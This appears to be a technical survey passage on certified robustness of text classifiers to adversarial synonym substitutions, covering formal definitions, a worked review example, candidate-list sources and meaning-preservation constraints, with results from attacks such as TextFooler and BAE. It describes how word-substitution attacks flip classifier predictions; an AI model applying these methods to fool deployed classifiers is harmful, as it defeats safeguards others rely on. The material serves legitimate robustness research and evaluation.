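# When no admissible word replacement changes a text classifier's prediction: what "robust on this document" means and how to justify it

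## What the claim says about one document

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an e-mail, or one of several topics for a news story. This label is the classifier's prediction. Many classifiers are neural networks, and some are large language models instructed to name a label. Classifiers can do well on ordinary text, yet replacing one word with a near-synonym sometimes changes the prediction. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The airline's response to the delayed flights was thoughtful". A language model will probably classify it as positive, but may classify it differently if "thoughtful" is replaced with "polite".

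Researchers call a classifier robust on a document when no permitted replacement of words changes its prediction. The idea came from computer vision, where tiny changes to an image can make a network mislabel it. The first methods for proving such robustness for text appeared in 2019, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues). The networks in both papers were small by today's standards, but the definition applies to a classifier of any size.

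An admissible replacement is a word swap that the stated rules permit. The rules usually consist of a candidate list, which contains the possible substitutes at a given position, and constraints, which are yes-or-no tests such as a minimum similarity score. A variant is the document after one or more admissible replacements. A flip is a variant whose prediction differs from the original document's.

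### A five-word review

In an invented example, the document is the review "a moving and funny film". The classifier sums one weight per word and a constant of −0.85, then predicts "positive" if the total exceeds 0 and "negative" otherwise.

| Word in the review | Weight | Candidates, with their weights |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 1.0 | touching (0.6), stirring (0.2) |
| funny | 0.8 | humorous (0.5), amusing (0.3) |
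| film | 0.1 | picture (−0.2), movie (−0.4) |
| a, and | 0 | none |

Any word outside the table has weight 0. The original review scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.85 = 1.05, so the prediction is "positive". Three words have two candidate replacements each, which makes 26 variants besides the original.

| Words replaced | Variants | Flips | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | −0.25 |
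| 3 | 8 | 7 | −0.75 |

Replacing "moving" with "stirring" lowers the score by 0.8, the largest drop from any single replacement, but the score stays positive at 0.25. Adding any second replacement makes it negative. For example, "a stirring and humorous film" scores −0.05. All four variants with two replacements that change the prediction contain "stirring". Among the variants with three replacements, only "a touching and humorous picture" stays positive, at 0.05.

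### The formula and its four parameters

Write f(x) for the prediction of classifier f on document x, and A(x) for the admissible set, which contains every variant that the rules permit and also x itself. The classifier is robust on x when

for every x' in A(x), f(x') = f(x).

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, define robustness to word replacements this way. The rules may also include a replacement budget r, the largest number of words that may change at once. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, apply the budget by forming every combination of candidates over all positions, then keeping only the texts that differ from the original in at most r words.

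The claim therefore has four parameters, and it is neither true nor false until all four are specified: the classifier, the document, the admissible set and the budget. For example, "The classifier is robust on 'a moving and funny film'" is true at r = 1 and false at r = 2. Removing "stirring" from the candidate list, with the classifier unchanged, makes the claim true at r = 2 as well, because the lowest score among the remaining variants is then 0.05.

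In published work, each parameter can differ from what a reader would assume. For the classifier, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, build a second classifier on top of an ordinary network. It returns the label that the network gives most often over randomly altered copies of the text. Their guarantee covers this second classifier, and an admissible replacement may still change the underlying network's prediction. The document can also differ. Wang and colleagues first cut the less informative words from a text and then compute the safe number of replacements on what is left, so a budget of 2 means two words of the shortened text.

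*CluCERT* formally defines the admissible set without a candidate list. Any word may replace any other, as long as no more than a given number of positions change, so "moving" could become "boring". Jia and colleagues point out that in an earlier attack, from which they adapted their rules, the permitted words depended on the current state of the text, so one swap could allow or rule out others. They instead base each position's list only on the original document, which makes A(x) a definite set.

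Authors can easily leave out the budget, but "robust" is a different claim when the budget is different. Jia and colleagues let every word change at once, as do Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) in *S-GBT*. In the five-word review, that amounts to r = 3, where the classifier fails badly. Ye and colleagues include a budget in their definition but mostly study the case where it equals the length of the text. Huang and colleagues trained their networks against up to three changes and tested them against one to six.

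### One flip refutes it, only full coverage proves it

Because the formula covers every variant, a single counterexample refutes robustness. In the example, "a stirring and humorous film" refutes it at r = 2, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once. Proving robustness at r = 1 takes an argument that covers all six one-word variants. Testing only some variants can mislead. At r = 2, 14 variants keep the prediction, so a tester who happened to try only those would find no counterexample even though the claim is false.

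Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap between a failed search and a proof with a seven-word sentence, "you 've seen them a million times", and a classifier that must withstand up to three typing errors. If each error replaces a character with one from a neighbouring key, there are 2,951 altered versions. A heuristic search tests only some of them, looking for the one most likely to change the prediction. When the search fails, they note, it is still unknown whether the classifier withstands the rest. Running the classifier on all 2,951 versions would answer that. Such exhaustive checking is feasible for a short sentence but quickly becomes infeasible for long texts with many candidates per word, which is why other kinds of proof exist.

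The two verdicts also differ in how easily a third party can check them. Yang and colleagues observe that a reported flip is easy to check, but a report of "no flip" could mean either that no flip exists or that the program has a bug.

They also question whether a single flip in an enormous set destroys a classifier's defences, and propose measuring the share of the admissible set that receives the right label instead. If we take the original prediction in the example as right, the share is 15 of 19 texts at r = 2 (79%) and 16 of 27 at r = 3 (59%). This number is useful if replacements come at random, as they might from careless writing. It is of little use against someone who picks the words on purpose, because that person needs only one flip and has no reason to try the other texts. The robustness claim is about deliberate replacements, and it corresponds to a share of exactly 100%.

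### Smaller sets inherit the result

If A(x) contains no flip, no subset of A(x) contains one. Robustness at r = 3 thus implies robustness at r = 2 and r = 1, and robustness under a candidate list implies robustness under any shorter list drawn from it. Each document therefore has a single largest safe budget for a given classifier and given lists, which Yang and colleagues call the maximum robustness radius. In the example it is 1. A flip with two changed words shows the radius is below 2, and a proof at r = 1 shows it is at least 1.

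Robustness does not guarantee robustness under a larger budget or a longer word list. The five-word review is robust at r = 1 but not at r = 2. It would also fail at r = 1 if a longer list allowed "moving" to be replaced with a word whose weight is −0.05 or less, since that one replacement would flip the prediction.

Methods of proof rely on this rule. Huang and colleagues examine a larger region that contains the admissible set and is easier to handle, and whatever they prove there also holds for the admissible set. However, as Jia and colleagues stress, a failed proof on the larger region does not show that the document has a flip. Suppose "stirring" is off the list and at most two words may change (r = 2). The document is robust, but a method that could only reason about changing all three words at once could not certify it. That method would have to include "a touching and amusing movie",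 which scores −0.35 but lies outside the budget.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the geometric version of the claim. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and some proofs cover every point within a certain distance of the original vectors. Infinitely many of those points match no word in the vocabulary. Robustness over the whole region implies robustness to the real words inside it, but the converse is generally false, because the prediction may change only at points that match no word.

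When the admissible set is very small, a verdict of "robust" can be true but uninformative. If no word of a document has a candidate replacement, A(x) contains only x, and the formula reduces to f(x) = f(x), which holds for every classifier. The same is true of every document at r = 0. The review "not for me" could easily have no candidates under a strict synonym list. Stricter lists leave more documents without candidates, so a verdict of "robust" means little unless the reader knows how many texts were in the admissible set. For the five-word review, the set contains 7 texts at r = 1, 19 at r = 2 and 27 at r = 3, including the original.

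### Constant is not the same as correct

The formula does not include the document's true label, so a prediction can stay the same across the whole admissible set and be wrong for every text in it.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use by what they compare a variant's prediction with. "Prediction change" compares it with the prediction on the original, as in the formula above. "Corrupted instance" compares it with the original's true label, and "error region" with the variant's own true label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still distinguishes the three.

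Suppose the author of the five-word review meant it sarcastically, so that its true label is "negative". At r = 1 the classifier is robust in the prediction-change sense, because all seven of its predictions are "positive". It is not robust in the corrupted-instance sense, because A(x) includes the original, which the classifier mislabels. At r = 2 the prediction flips to "negative" on the variant "a stirring and humorous film", which is the label the original should have received. The error-region test would require a true label for every variant, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that in practice such labels usually do not exist.

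According to Diochnos and colleagues, the definitions coincide when the classifier is right on the original document and small changes don't alter the true label. The second condition may not hold for text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska warn that "good" and "bad" often lie close together in the vector representations from which researchers draw candidate replacements. If swapping them changes the true label, a classifier that was right on the original and keeps its prediction is wrong on the changed document.

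If all variants share the original's true label, the classifier gets every member of A(x) right exactly when its prediction is right on x and never changes, because x itself belongs to A(x). The two definitions can therefore disagree only on documents that the classifier already gets wrong.

Papers on text classifiers tend to describe robustness as an unchanged prediction, but their formulas also require the prediction to be correct. Huang and colleagues write of prediction consistency, but their condition is that the true label must score at least as high as every other label. Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to change the prediction, but their certificate requires the prediction to be the true label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, introduce robustness as the same class throughout a region and later measure it against a class fixed in advance.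 Bouri and colleagues combine both requirements in f(x') = f(x) = y, where y is the label, but describe this as a prediction that stays unchanged. Jia and colleagues and Yang and colleagues explicitly require a correct prediction. Wang and colleagues and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska require only that the prediction stay the same.

The choice between constancy and correctness affects any reported percentage of robust documents, because a count based on constancy includes documents that the classifier consistently gets wrong. A classifier that labels everything "positive" is useless, but by constancy it is robust on every document, for every admissible set and every budget. By correctness, it is still robust on every positive document, which is half of a balanced test set. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applies the prediction-change measure of robustness, the average amount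 of change needed to alter a prediction, only to a "non-constant" classifier; no amount of change would alter a constant classifier's prediction. The cleanest practice is to report both whether the prediction on a document is constant over the admissible set and whether it is correct.

### Flip found, absence proved, undecided

A check of the claim either finds a flip, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. The annual competition for programs that verify neural networks scores programs on these same three outcomes. In the 2026 edition, a correct proof or a correct counterexample earned 10 points, a time-out, a crash or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The benchmarks include a text task with 1,080 questions about two small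 sentence classifiers and a limit of 20 seconds per question (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One of the classifiers detects when a user is asking whether the other party is a robot.

The changed text is itself the evidence of a flip, and the organisers re-run each counterexample before they accept it. The result can still be unclear when a score is very close to the boundary, because rounding can put it on different sides in different software. Since 2026 the organisers have put counterexamples that succeed only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. These still earn points, but they cannot count against a rival program that claims a proof.

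A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with planted counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. A program that reports a proof that there are none very likely has a bug. In the competition's vocabulary, "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that none does, but not every "unsat" rests on a proof. One 2025 entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, and its author describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

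The undecided outcome has several causes. Casadio and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which reach a definite answer if they have enough time, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown" because their approximations are too coarse. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues abstains when the votes for the two leading labels are too close to separate statistically. A heuristic search that finds no flip is also undecided, however long it ran. If the search stops after scoring five of the six one-word variants of the film review, the check is undecided both at r = 1, where no flip exists, and at r = 2, where there are four.

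## Building the list of replacements

Researchers usually generate candidate lists by rule from an existing resource rather than writing them by hand, and the choice of resource can determine whether a document counts as robust.

Suppose the table for the five-word review also lists "flick", with weight −1.0, as a third candidate for "film". (Unlisted words have had weight 0 until now, but giving "flick" a different weight changes none of the earlier scores.) The variant "a moving and funny flick" scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.85 = −0.05, so one replacement now flips the prediction. The classifier is no longer robust at r = 1, as it was when there were six one-word variants instead of seven. Keeping three candidates per word instead of two could be enough to cause this change.

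### Where candidates come from

Candidate replacements most often come from word vectors. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks (programs that search for flips) in one software package. Six take candidates from "counter-fitted" word vectors, two from the language model BERT, and one each from the databases WordNet and HowNet. The others mostly misspell, delete or inflect words.

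Ordinary word vectors, such as GloVe, place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Counter-fitting (Mrkšić et al., 2016) adjusts the trained vectors by pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart, while trying to preserve the other original distances. The candidates for a word are then its nearest neighbours, up to a maximum number and within a maximum distance. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues took the 8 nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and later papers copied both numbers. The cap shortens the list for a word with many close neighbours, while the distance limit can leave an isolated word with no candidates.

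The paraphrase database PPDB supplied synonym pairs for counter-fitting and can also be used directly as a list of candidate replacements. Its compilers paired English words and phrases that share a translation in another language. It comes in several sizes, from a small set of high-scoring pairs to a very large one with many doubtful pairs, and the size chosen determines the length of the candidate lists.

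WordNet is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning. The candidates for a word are the other members of its sets, which for "film" include "flick". This method has no distance threshold to tune. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports about three candidates per word on average from WordNet, and about as many from word vectors filtered by a language model.

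HowNet gave Zang and colleagues an average of 11 to 14 replacements per word. Its editors labelled each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with basic units of meaning called sememes, of which there are about 2,000. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if some sense of the first has the same labels as some sense of the second. With so few labels for so many words, the matches can be loose. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet has no replacements and HowNet has 63, including "cake", "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues consider many of HowNet's candidates appropriate. Replacing "pie" with "ham" may well be harmless for a sentiment classifier, but a classifier that sorts recipes ought to change its answer.

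An attack can find candidate replacements with a masked language model, usually BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The attack hides a word and keeps a chosen number of the model's top predictions. These candidates fit the sentence but may not have the same meaning as the original word. For example, both "sad" and "humorous" fit in "a moving and … film". Zang and colleagues warn that both language models and word vectors can supply antonyms and words that are merely related, so attacks add a similarity test as a constraint.

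The last option is to have no list and let any word in the vocabulary replace any other, so only the budget limits the set. *CluCERT* and *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) both do this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the five-word review has 249,995 one-word variants instead of six. One of them, "a movie and funny film", scores −0.35 and flips the prediction.

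A proof that covers the whole vocabulary holds for any list an attacker uses, as long as the attacker stays within the budget. But it requires the classifier to keep its label even when the replacements turn the text into nonsense or reverse its meaning. This is hard when the label depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues could certify at least half of their test texts against any five replacements when classifying news by topic, but against only two when classifying short film reviews by sentiment. They point out that sentiment often depends on a few specific words.

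### Fixing the set before the search

An attack can build its list of replacements as it runs, but a claim that no admissible replacement changes the prediction requires a definite set of texts from the start.

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues works on 60 altered versions of the document at a time. To alter a version, it picks a word at random, looks up that word's eight neighbours and ranks them with a language model by how well they fit the surrounding words. It keeps the best four and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. Then it mixes pairs of versions word by word and alters the results again, for up to 20 rounds.

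The attack computes both the neighbours and the language-model scores from the text as already altered. Suppose the language model accepts "picture" after "funny" but rejects it after "amusing". The attack can then turn "a moving and funny film" into "a moving and amusing picture" by changing "film" first, but not by changing "funny" first. Whether the result is admissible therefore depends on the order of the changes, and a reader cannot tell that order from the finished text.

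The neighbour lists also change during the attack. Once "stirring" has replaced "moving", the attack looks up the neighbours of "stirring", which might include "rousing" even if the list for "moving" does not. The result, "a rousing and funny film", differs from the original in one word but took two replacements, so whether it counts at r = 1 depends on whether r limits the number of words changed or the number of replacements made. "Rousing" has weight 0, so the text scores 0.05, below 0.25, the lowest score among the original six one-word variants.

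Replacing a word repeatedly can also change its meaning a little at a time. Jia and colleagues followed the chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 of the words form a single connected group, which includes "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". Each link joins two words whose vectors are close, but the words at the ends of a chain can be opposites.

Jia and colleagues called the result a "hard-to-define attack surface" and made three modifications. Basing every list on the original document removes the dependence on order, and letting each position change at most once stops the drift in meaning. Fixed lists also save time because the language model doesn't have to rescore the candidates in every round.

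They also replaced the language model with a faster one. The old model was so slow that Alzantot and colleagues could give it only one word on either side of the replacement, so a candidate could pass by fitting only those two words. The new model uses six words on either side. A candidate stays on the list unless it lowers the log-probability of that stretch of text by more than 5.

Finally, they train the classifier on all the neighbours and apply the language-model test only when testing it, because the classifier might otherwise adapt to one particular language model. Any robustness to the larger set of replacements used in training also holds for the smaller set used in testing.

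A drawback of fixing the lists is that the language model scores each candidate with the rest of the original text unchanged, and never scores combinations. If fifteen words change at once, each replacement was accepted in a context that the other fourteen have since altered.

An attack with clearly stated rules can still produce texts that break them. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found that the original programs for two well-known attacks, including that of Alzantot and colleagues, mix versions of a text without checking the result against the constraints. A mixed text that changes the prediction may therefore not be an admissible variant. Yoo and colleagues added the check in their own implementation.

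### The same classifier with different lists

Yoo and colleagues also measured how much the source of candidates matters. They varied the source while attacking the same BERT classifiers with the same beam search, which keeps the eight most promising texts at each step. The table shows the attack success rate on Yelp business reviews, on single sentences from film reviews, and on SNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

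| Source of candidates | Similarity tests | Yelp | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | between the two words, and between the two texts | 42.7% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| WordNet | between the two texts | 67.3% | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HowNet | between the two texts | 95.6% | 81.2% | 89.4% |

A reader would conclude from the first row alone that most Yelp reviews withstand replacement, and from the last alone that almost none do. The search method mattered less. With counter-fitted vectors on Yelp, the ten search variants that Yoo and colleagues tried had success rates from 29.9% to 47.2%.

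The rows also differed in the constraints on replacements. All three sets require the new word to be the same part of speech, and every similarity threshold is 0.9. But only candidates from word vectors also have to pass a word-by-word similarity test, and the test between texts uses a different measure for WordNet than for the other two. The authors left out the word-by-word test for WordNet and HowNet because some words in those databases might have no vector, and because they trusted a curated database to supply similar words.

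Zang and colleagues' results suggest that this extra test explains much of the gap. They also attacked BERT on single sentences from film reviews, using a dataset built on the same collection. Both teams tried particle swarm optimization, a search that moves a population of texts towards the best ones found so far.

| Source of candidates | Yoo and colleagues | Zang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
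| Word vectors | 21.8% | 74.4% |
| WordNet | 65.4% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 82.4% | 91.2% |

The sources rank in the same order, but the gap between word vectors and HowNet shrinks from about 61 points to 17. Some of this could be because the two teams trained their classifiers separately and sampled different sentences. But the figure for word vectors, the source to which Yoo and colleagues applied the additional test, differs between the teams far more than the other two figures do.

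Settings change the list of replacements even when the source stays the same. When Zang and colleagues loosened the distance and language-model limits on word-vector candidates, the success rate of a genetic search against BERT on these sentences rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but more of the altered texts changed meaning. "Counter-fitted vectors" can therefore refer to many different lists, and a published result means little without the settings. TextAttack's documentation, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search or from looser rules.

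### Practical faults in the lists

Many words have no candidate replacements. Jia and colleagues found that 24,389 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary had no neighbour within the distance limit, and words outside the vocabulary never have any. A classifier trained to withstand replacements can exploit this by relying on words that cannot be replaced. Jia and colleagues call this a valid way to achieve a high score but "not a valid robustness strategy in general". They therefore deleted all words outside the vocabulary before passing the text to the classifier. This only partly solves the problem, because vocabulary words without neighbours remain. The attacks in Morris and colleagues' package also leave very common words such as "the" unchanged, so a classifier can rely on those too.

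Inflected forms cause two problems. First, a database may list only the dictionary form, so a direct lookup of "films" finds nothing. Zang and colleagues reduce each word to its dictionary form, look up the candidates and put each candidate back into the original inflection. Second, each form has its own word vector, so different forms of one word may count as neighbours. Jia and colleagues print an altered review in which the three leads "was all good actors", and another in which "actors" has become "protagonists". Both replacements are admissible, although the first breaks the grammar and the second slightly changes the meaning.

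Words with several senses are harder to handle, because a word has only one vector for all its meanings. In the same reviews, "badly written" becomes "desperately written", though "desperately" can replace "badly" only in phrases like "badly needed". "Catch phrases" becomes "captures phrases", and "save the film" becomes "save the cinema". All three replacements passed the language-model test, which is meant to catch such errors. HowNet and WordNet list the senses separately, but a program that accepts a match with any sense, as Zang and colleagues do, can still choose a replacement that fits the wrong one.

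The classifier may also divide text differently from the replacement list. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing one word can change several pieces of the input, or even the number of pieces. A budget of r = 1 still means one word. Attacks that operate on pieces can create non-words. Morris and colleagues give the example of "aren't" becoming "aren'too" because the program replaced the final piece with a complete word. Their software prevents this by keeping the original text alongside the pieces. When BERT proposes the candidates, it fills in one piece at a time, so an attack has to combine several predictions to produce a word made of several pieces.

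### Training on the list used for testing

Many defences use the same candidate list to train the classifier and later to test it. Suppose a defender retrains the film-review classifier until every candidate in the original table has the same weight as the word it replaces. All 27 texts in the admissible set then score 1.05, and the classifier is robust at r = 3. But if "flick" was not on the list and kept its weight of −1.0, "a moving and funny flick" still scores −0.05, which changes the prediction.

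Zeng and colleagues object that earlier certified defences assume the defender knows how the attacker will choose synonyms. Real attacks may allow up to 50 synonyms per word or generate candidates with BERT. They also say their comparison with *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues' voting method, is unfair, partly because *SAFER* uses the same synonym table as TextFooler, one of the attacks in the test.

Zeng and colleagues' measurements do not show that the shared table helped much. On news topics, *SAFER* with majority voting kept 78.6% accuracy under TextFooler and 78.4% under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words and uses no synonym table. When they averaged the network's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 26.1% and 31.9%. The method of combining the copies mattered far more than the list, and the researchers suspect that near-unanimous votes give the attack's search too little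 information.

Bouri and colleagues report another case where changing the list barely affected accuracy. A small network trained by the method of Jia and colleagues kept 76.0% accuracy on long film reviews under an attack with counter-fitted candidates, and 75.9% under attacks that used WordNet and HowNet. These figures come from searches, though, and the proof for such a network covers only the list used to compute it. Testing on a second list not used in training is an easy way to check whether the result carries over.

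Recent papers mostly keep the old lists. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) call it unrealistic to assume access to the attacker's synonyms, and Bouri and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026. Both papers still define the admissible set as a word's 8 nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5, but they test against attacks that draw on counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet. For BERT, the 2025 paper uses TextFooler's default settings. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) draw replacements from GloVe vectors in a genetic search, much as Alzantot and colleagues did in 2018.

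The list depends on the word vectors as well as the two familiar numbers. Both papers by Bouri and his co-authors place the neighbours in "the GloVe embedding space" and cite Jia and colleagues for the setting, but Jia and colleagues measured distances between counter-fitted vectors. The same word can have different neighbours in the two spaces, so rebuilding the admissible set also requires the exact vector file.

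## Setting the constraints so that variants keep the meaning

A candidate list usually contains some words that do not fit, such as "desperately" for "badly", and the constraints have to filter them out. Researchers who propose a set of replacements tend to assume that the filtering works. Jia and colleagues call their replacements "label-preserving". Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the TextFooler attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and wrote that its altered texts keep their meaning, their grammar and the label a person would give them. When other researchers showed such texts to people, the results supported the claim about labels much more than the claims about meaning and grammar.

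### What each constraint measures

Word-vector similarity between a replacement and the original word is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A replacement passes if the cosine reaches a stated minimum. Some papers set a maximum distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1 the two rules are interchangeable, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine. A maximum distance of 0.5 is then equivalent to a minimum cosine of 0.875, and a maximum *squared* distance of 0.5 to a minimum cosine of 0.75. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.75 as the cosine threshold of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, so the "0.5" that later papers copied may well be a squared distance.

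A sentence encoder is a network that turns a text into a single vector. Sentence-encoder similarity is again a cosine, between the vectors of the original text and the variant. Many attacks encode only the replaced word and the seven words on either side instead of the whole text.

A part-of-speech test lets a noun replace only a noun and a verb only a verb. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of hand-written rules, can reject variants with more errors than the original. Language-model likelihood measures how predictable the wording is, and awkward phrasing lowers it. Papers often report perplexity, which rises as likelihood falls. A cap on the share of words changed sets the replacement budget as a percentage, so a 40% cap allows two changes in the five-word review and 80 in a 200-word review.

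These measures have hardly changed. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) filters synonyms by part of speech, then scores each altered text by sentence-encoder similarity, share of words changed, LanguageTool errors and perplexity under the language model GPT-2. It combines the four scores in a weighted sum, so better fluency can offset lower similarity. This sum can guide a search towards better texts, but it defines an admissible set only with a cut-off.

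### How well the measures detect a changed meaning

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested three of these constraints on short news texts. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they collected synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in a wrong sense, antonyms and other forms of the same word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" has the right sense and "urge" a wrong one. They then measured how well word-vector similarity separated the right-sense synonyms from each of the other groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

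Antonyms were easy to separate from real synonyms (0.980), as one would hope with counter-fitted vectors, but wrong-sense synonyms were harder to separate (0.627). Other forms of the same word scored below chance (0.433) because they tend to be closer to the original word than real synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms and keep inflectional changes, which are mostly ungrammatical.

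The sentence encoder did not help exclude antonyms, because swapping them in lowered the similarity about as much as swapping in synonyms. Texts with up to ten words replaced by random common words still scored roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often use thresholds of about 0.85 or lower. LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form in 1,039 correct texts, the checker found 0.97 errors per text.

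Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to judge single word replacements. The workers saw each replacement highlighted in a short fragment of text and rated from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
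|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS (candidates from WordNet) | none | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack (candidates from BERT) | none | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE (candidates from BERT) | none | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold but the worst ratings. When Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's word-similarity threshold of 0.5 to the other three attacks, the success rates against BERT on news topics dropped from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. Most of the changed predictions had depended on words that fail even a lenient comparison with the original. Both similarity scores rose with the ratings, so they can be used to remove the worst replacements, but neither is enough to decide whether a particular replacement keeps the meaning.

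### Four aims and two stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues sort constraints by four aims and illustrate each with a change that violates it, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails to preserve the meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Heavy misspelling violates overlap, which is character-by-character similarity to the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" violates non-suspicion, because a reader may guess that someone has altered the line.

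Which aims matter depends on the situation. A student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text, whereas people who share an illegal PDF don't mind if it looks altered. For a claim of robustness, meaning matters most because the correct label usually depends on it. But if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label even though it keeps the meaning.

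Morris and colleagues then examined flips from TextFooler and the genetic attack on film and business reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 flips on whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. The wording of the question matters because people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to agree when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

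The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the predictions TextFooler changed and 32% of those the genetic attack changed. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which occurred 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. When shown single sentences from film reviews, judges correctly identified them as real or altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

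To find better thresholds, the researchers asked people about word pairs at different levels of similarity and settled on a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. They also switched to a sentence encoder based on BERT, so 0.98 is not on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878. They added LanguageTool as a third constraint and left TextFooler's search unchanged. MNLI in the table is the same kind of task as SNLI.

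| Dataset | Meaning rating, old rules | Meaning rating, new rules | Attack success, old rules | Attack success, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, with the same type of classifier and the same search. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop. On Yelp, removing it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

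The same comparison showed that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack because its constraints were looser. Under identical constraints, the genetic search did slightly better (12.0% against 10.6% on film review sentences under the new rules).

### Losing some meaning without changing the label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-replacement attacks at default settings against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sentiment datasets. Each of 378 participants read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, none longer than 50 words, and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether it was written by a human or altered by a computer. Participants then examined four more altered texts, first without the originals and later beside them.

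Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The gap of 17 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the damage than the 28% of altered texts they labelled wrongly, since people also disagree with the dataset about untouched texts. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Correctly labelled by people |
|---|---|
| BAE, CLARE | 55.4% each |
| PSO | 63.5% |
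| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

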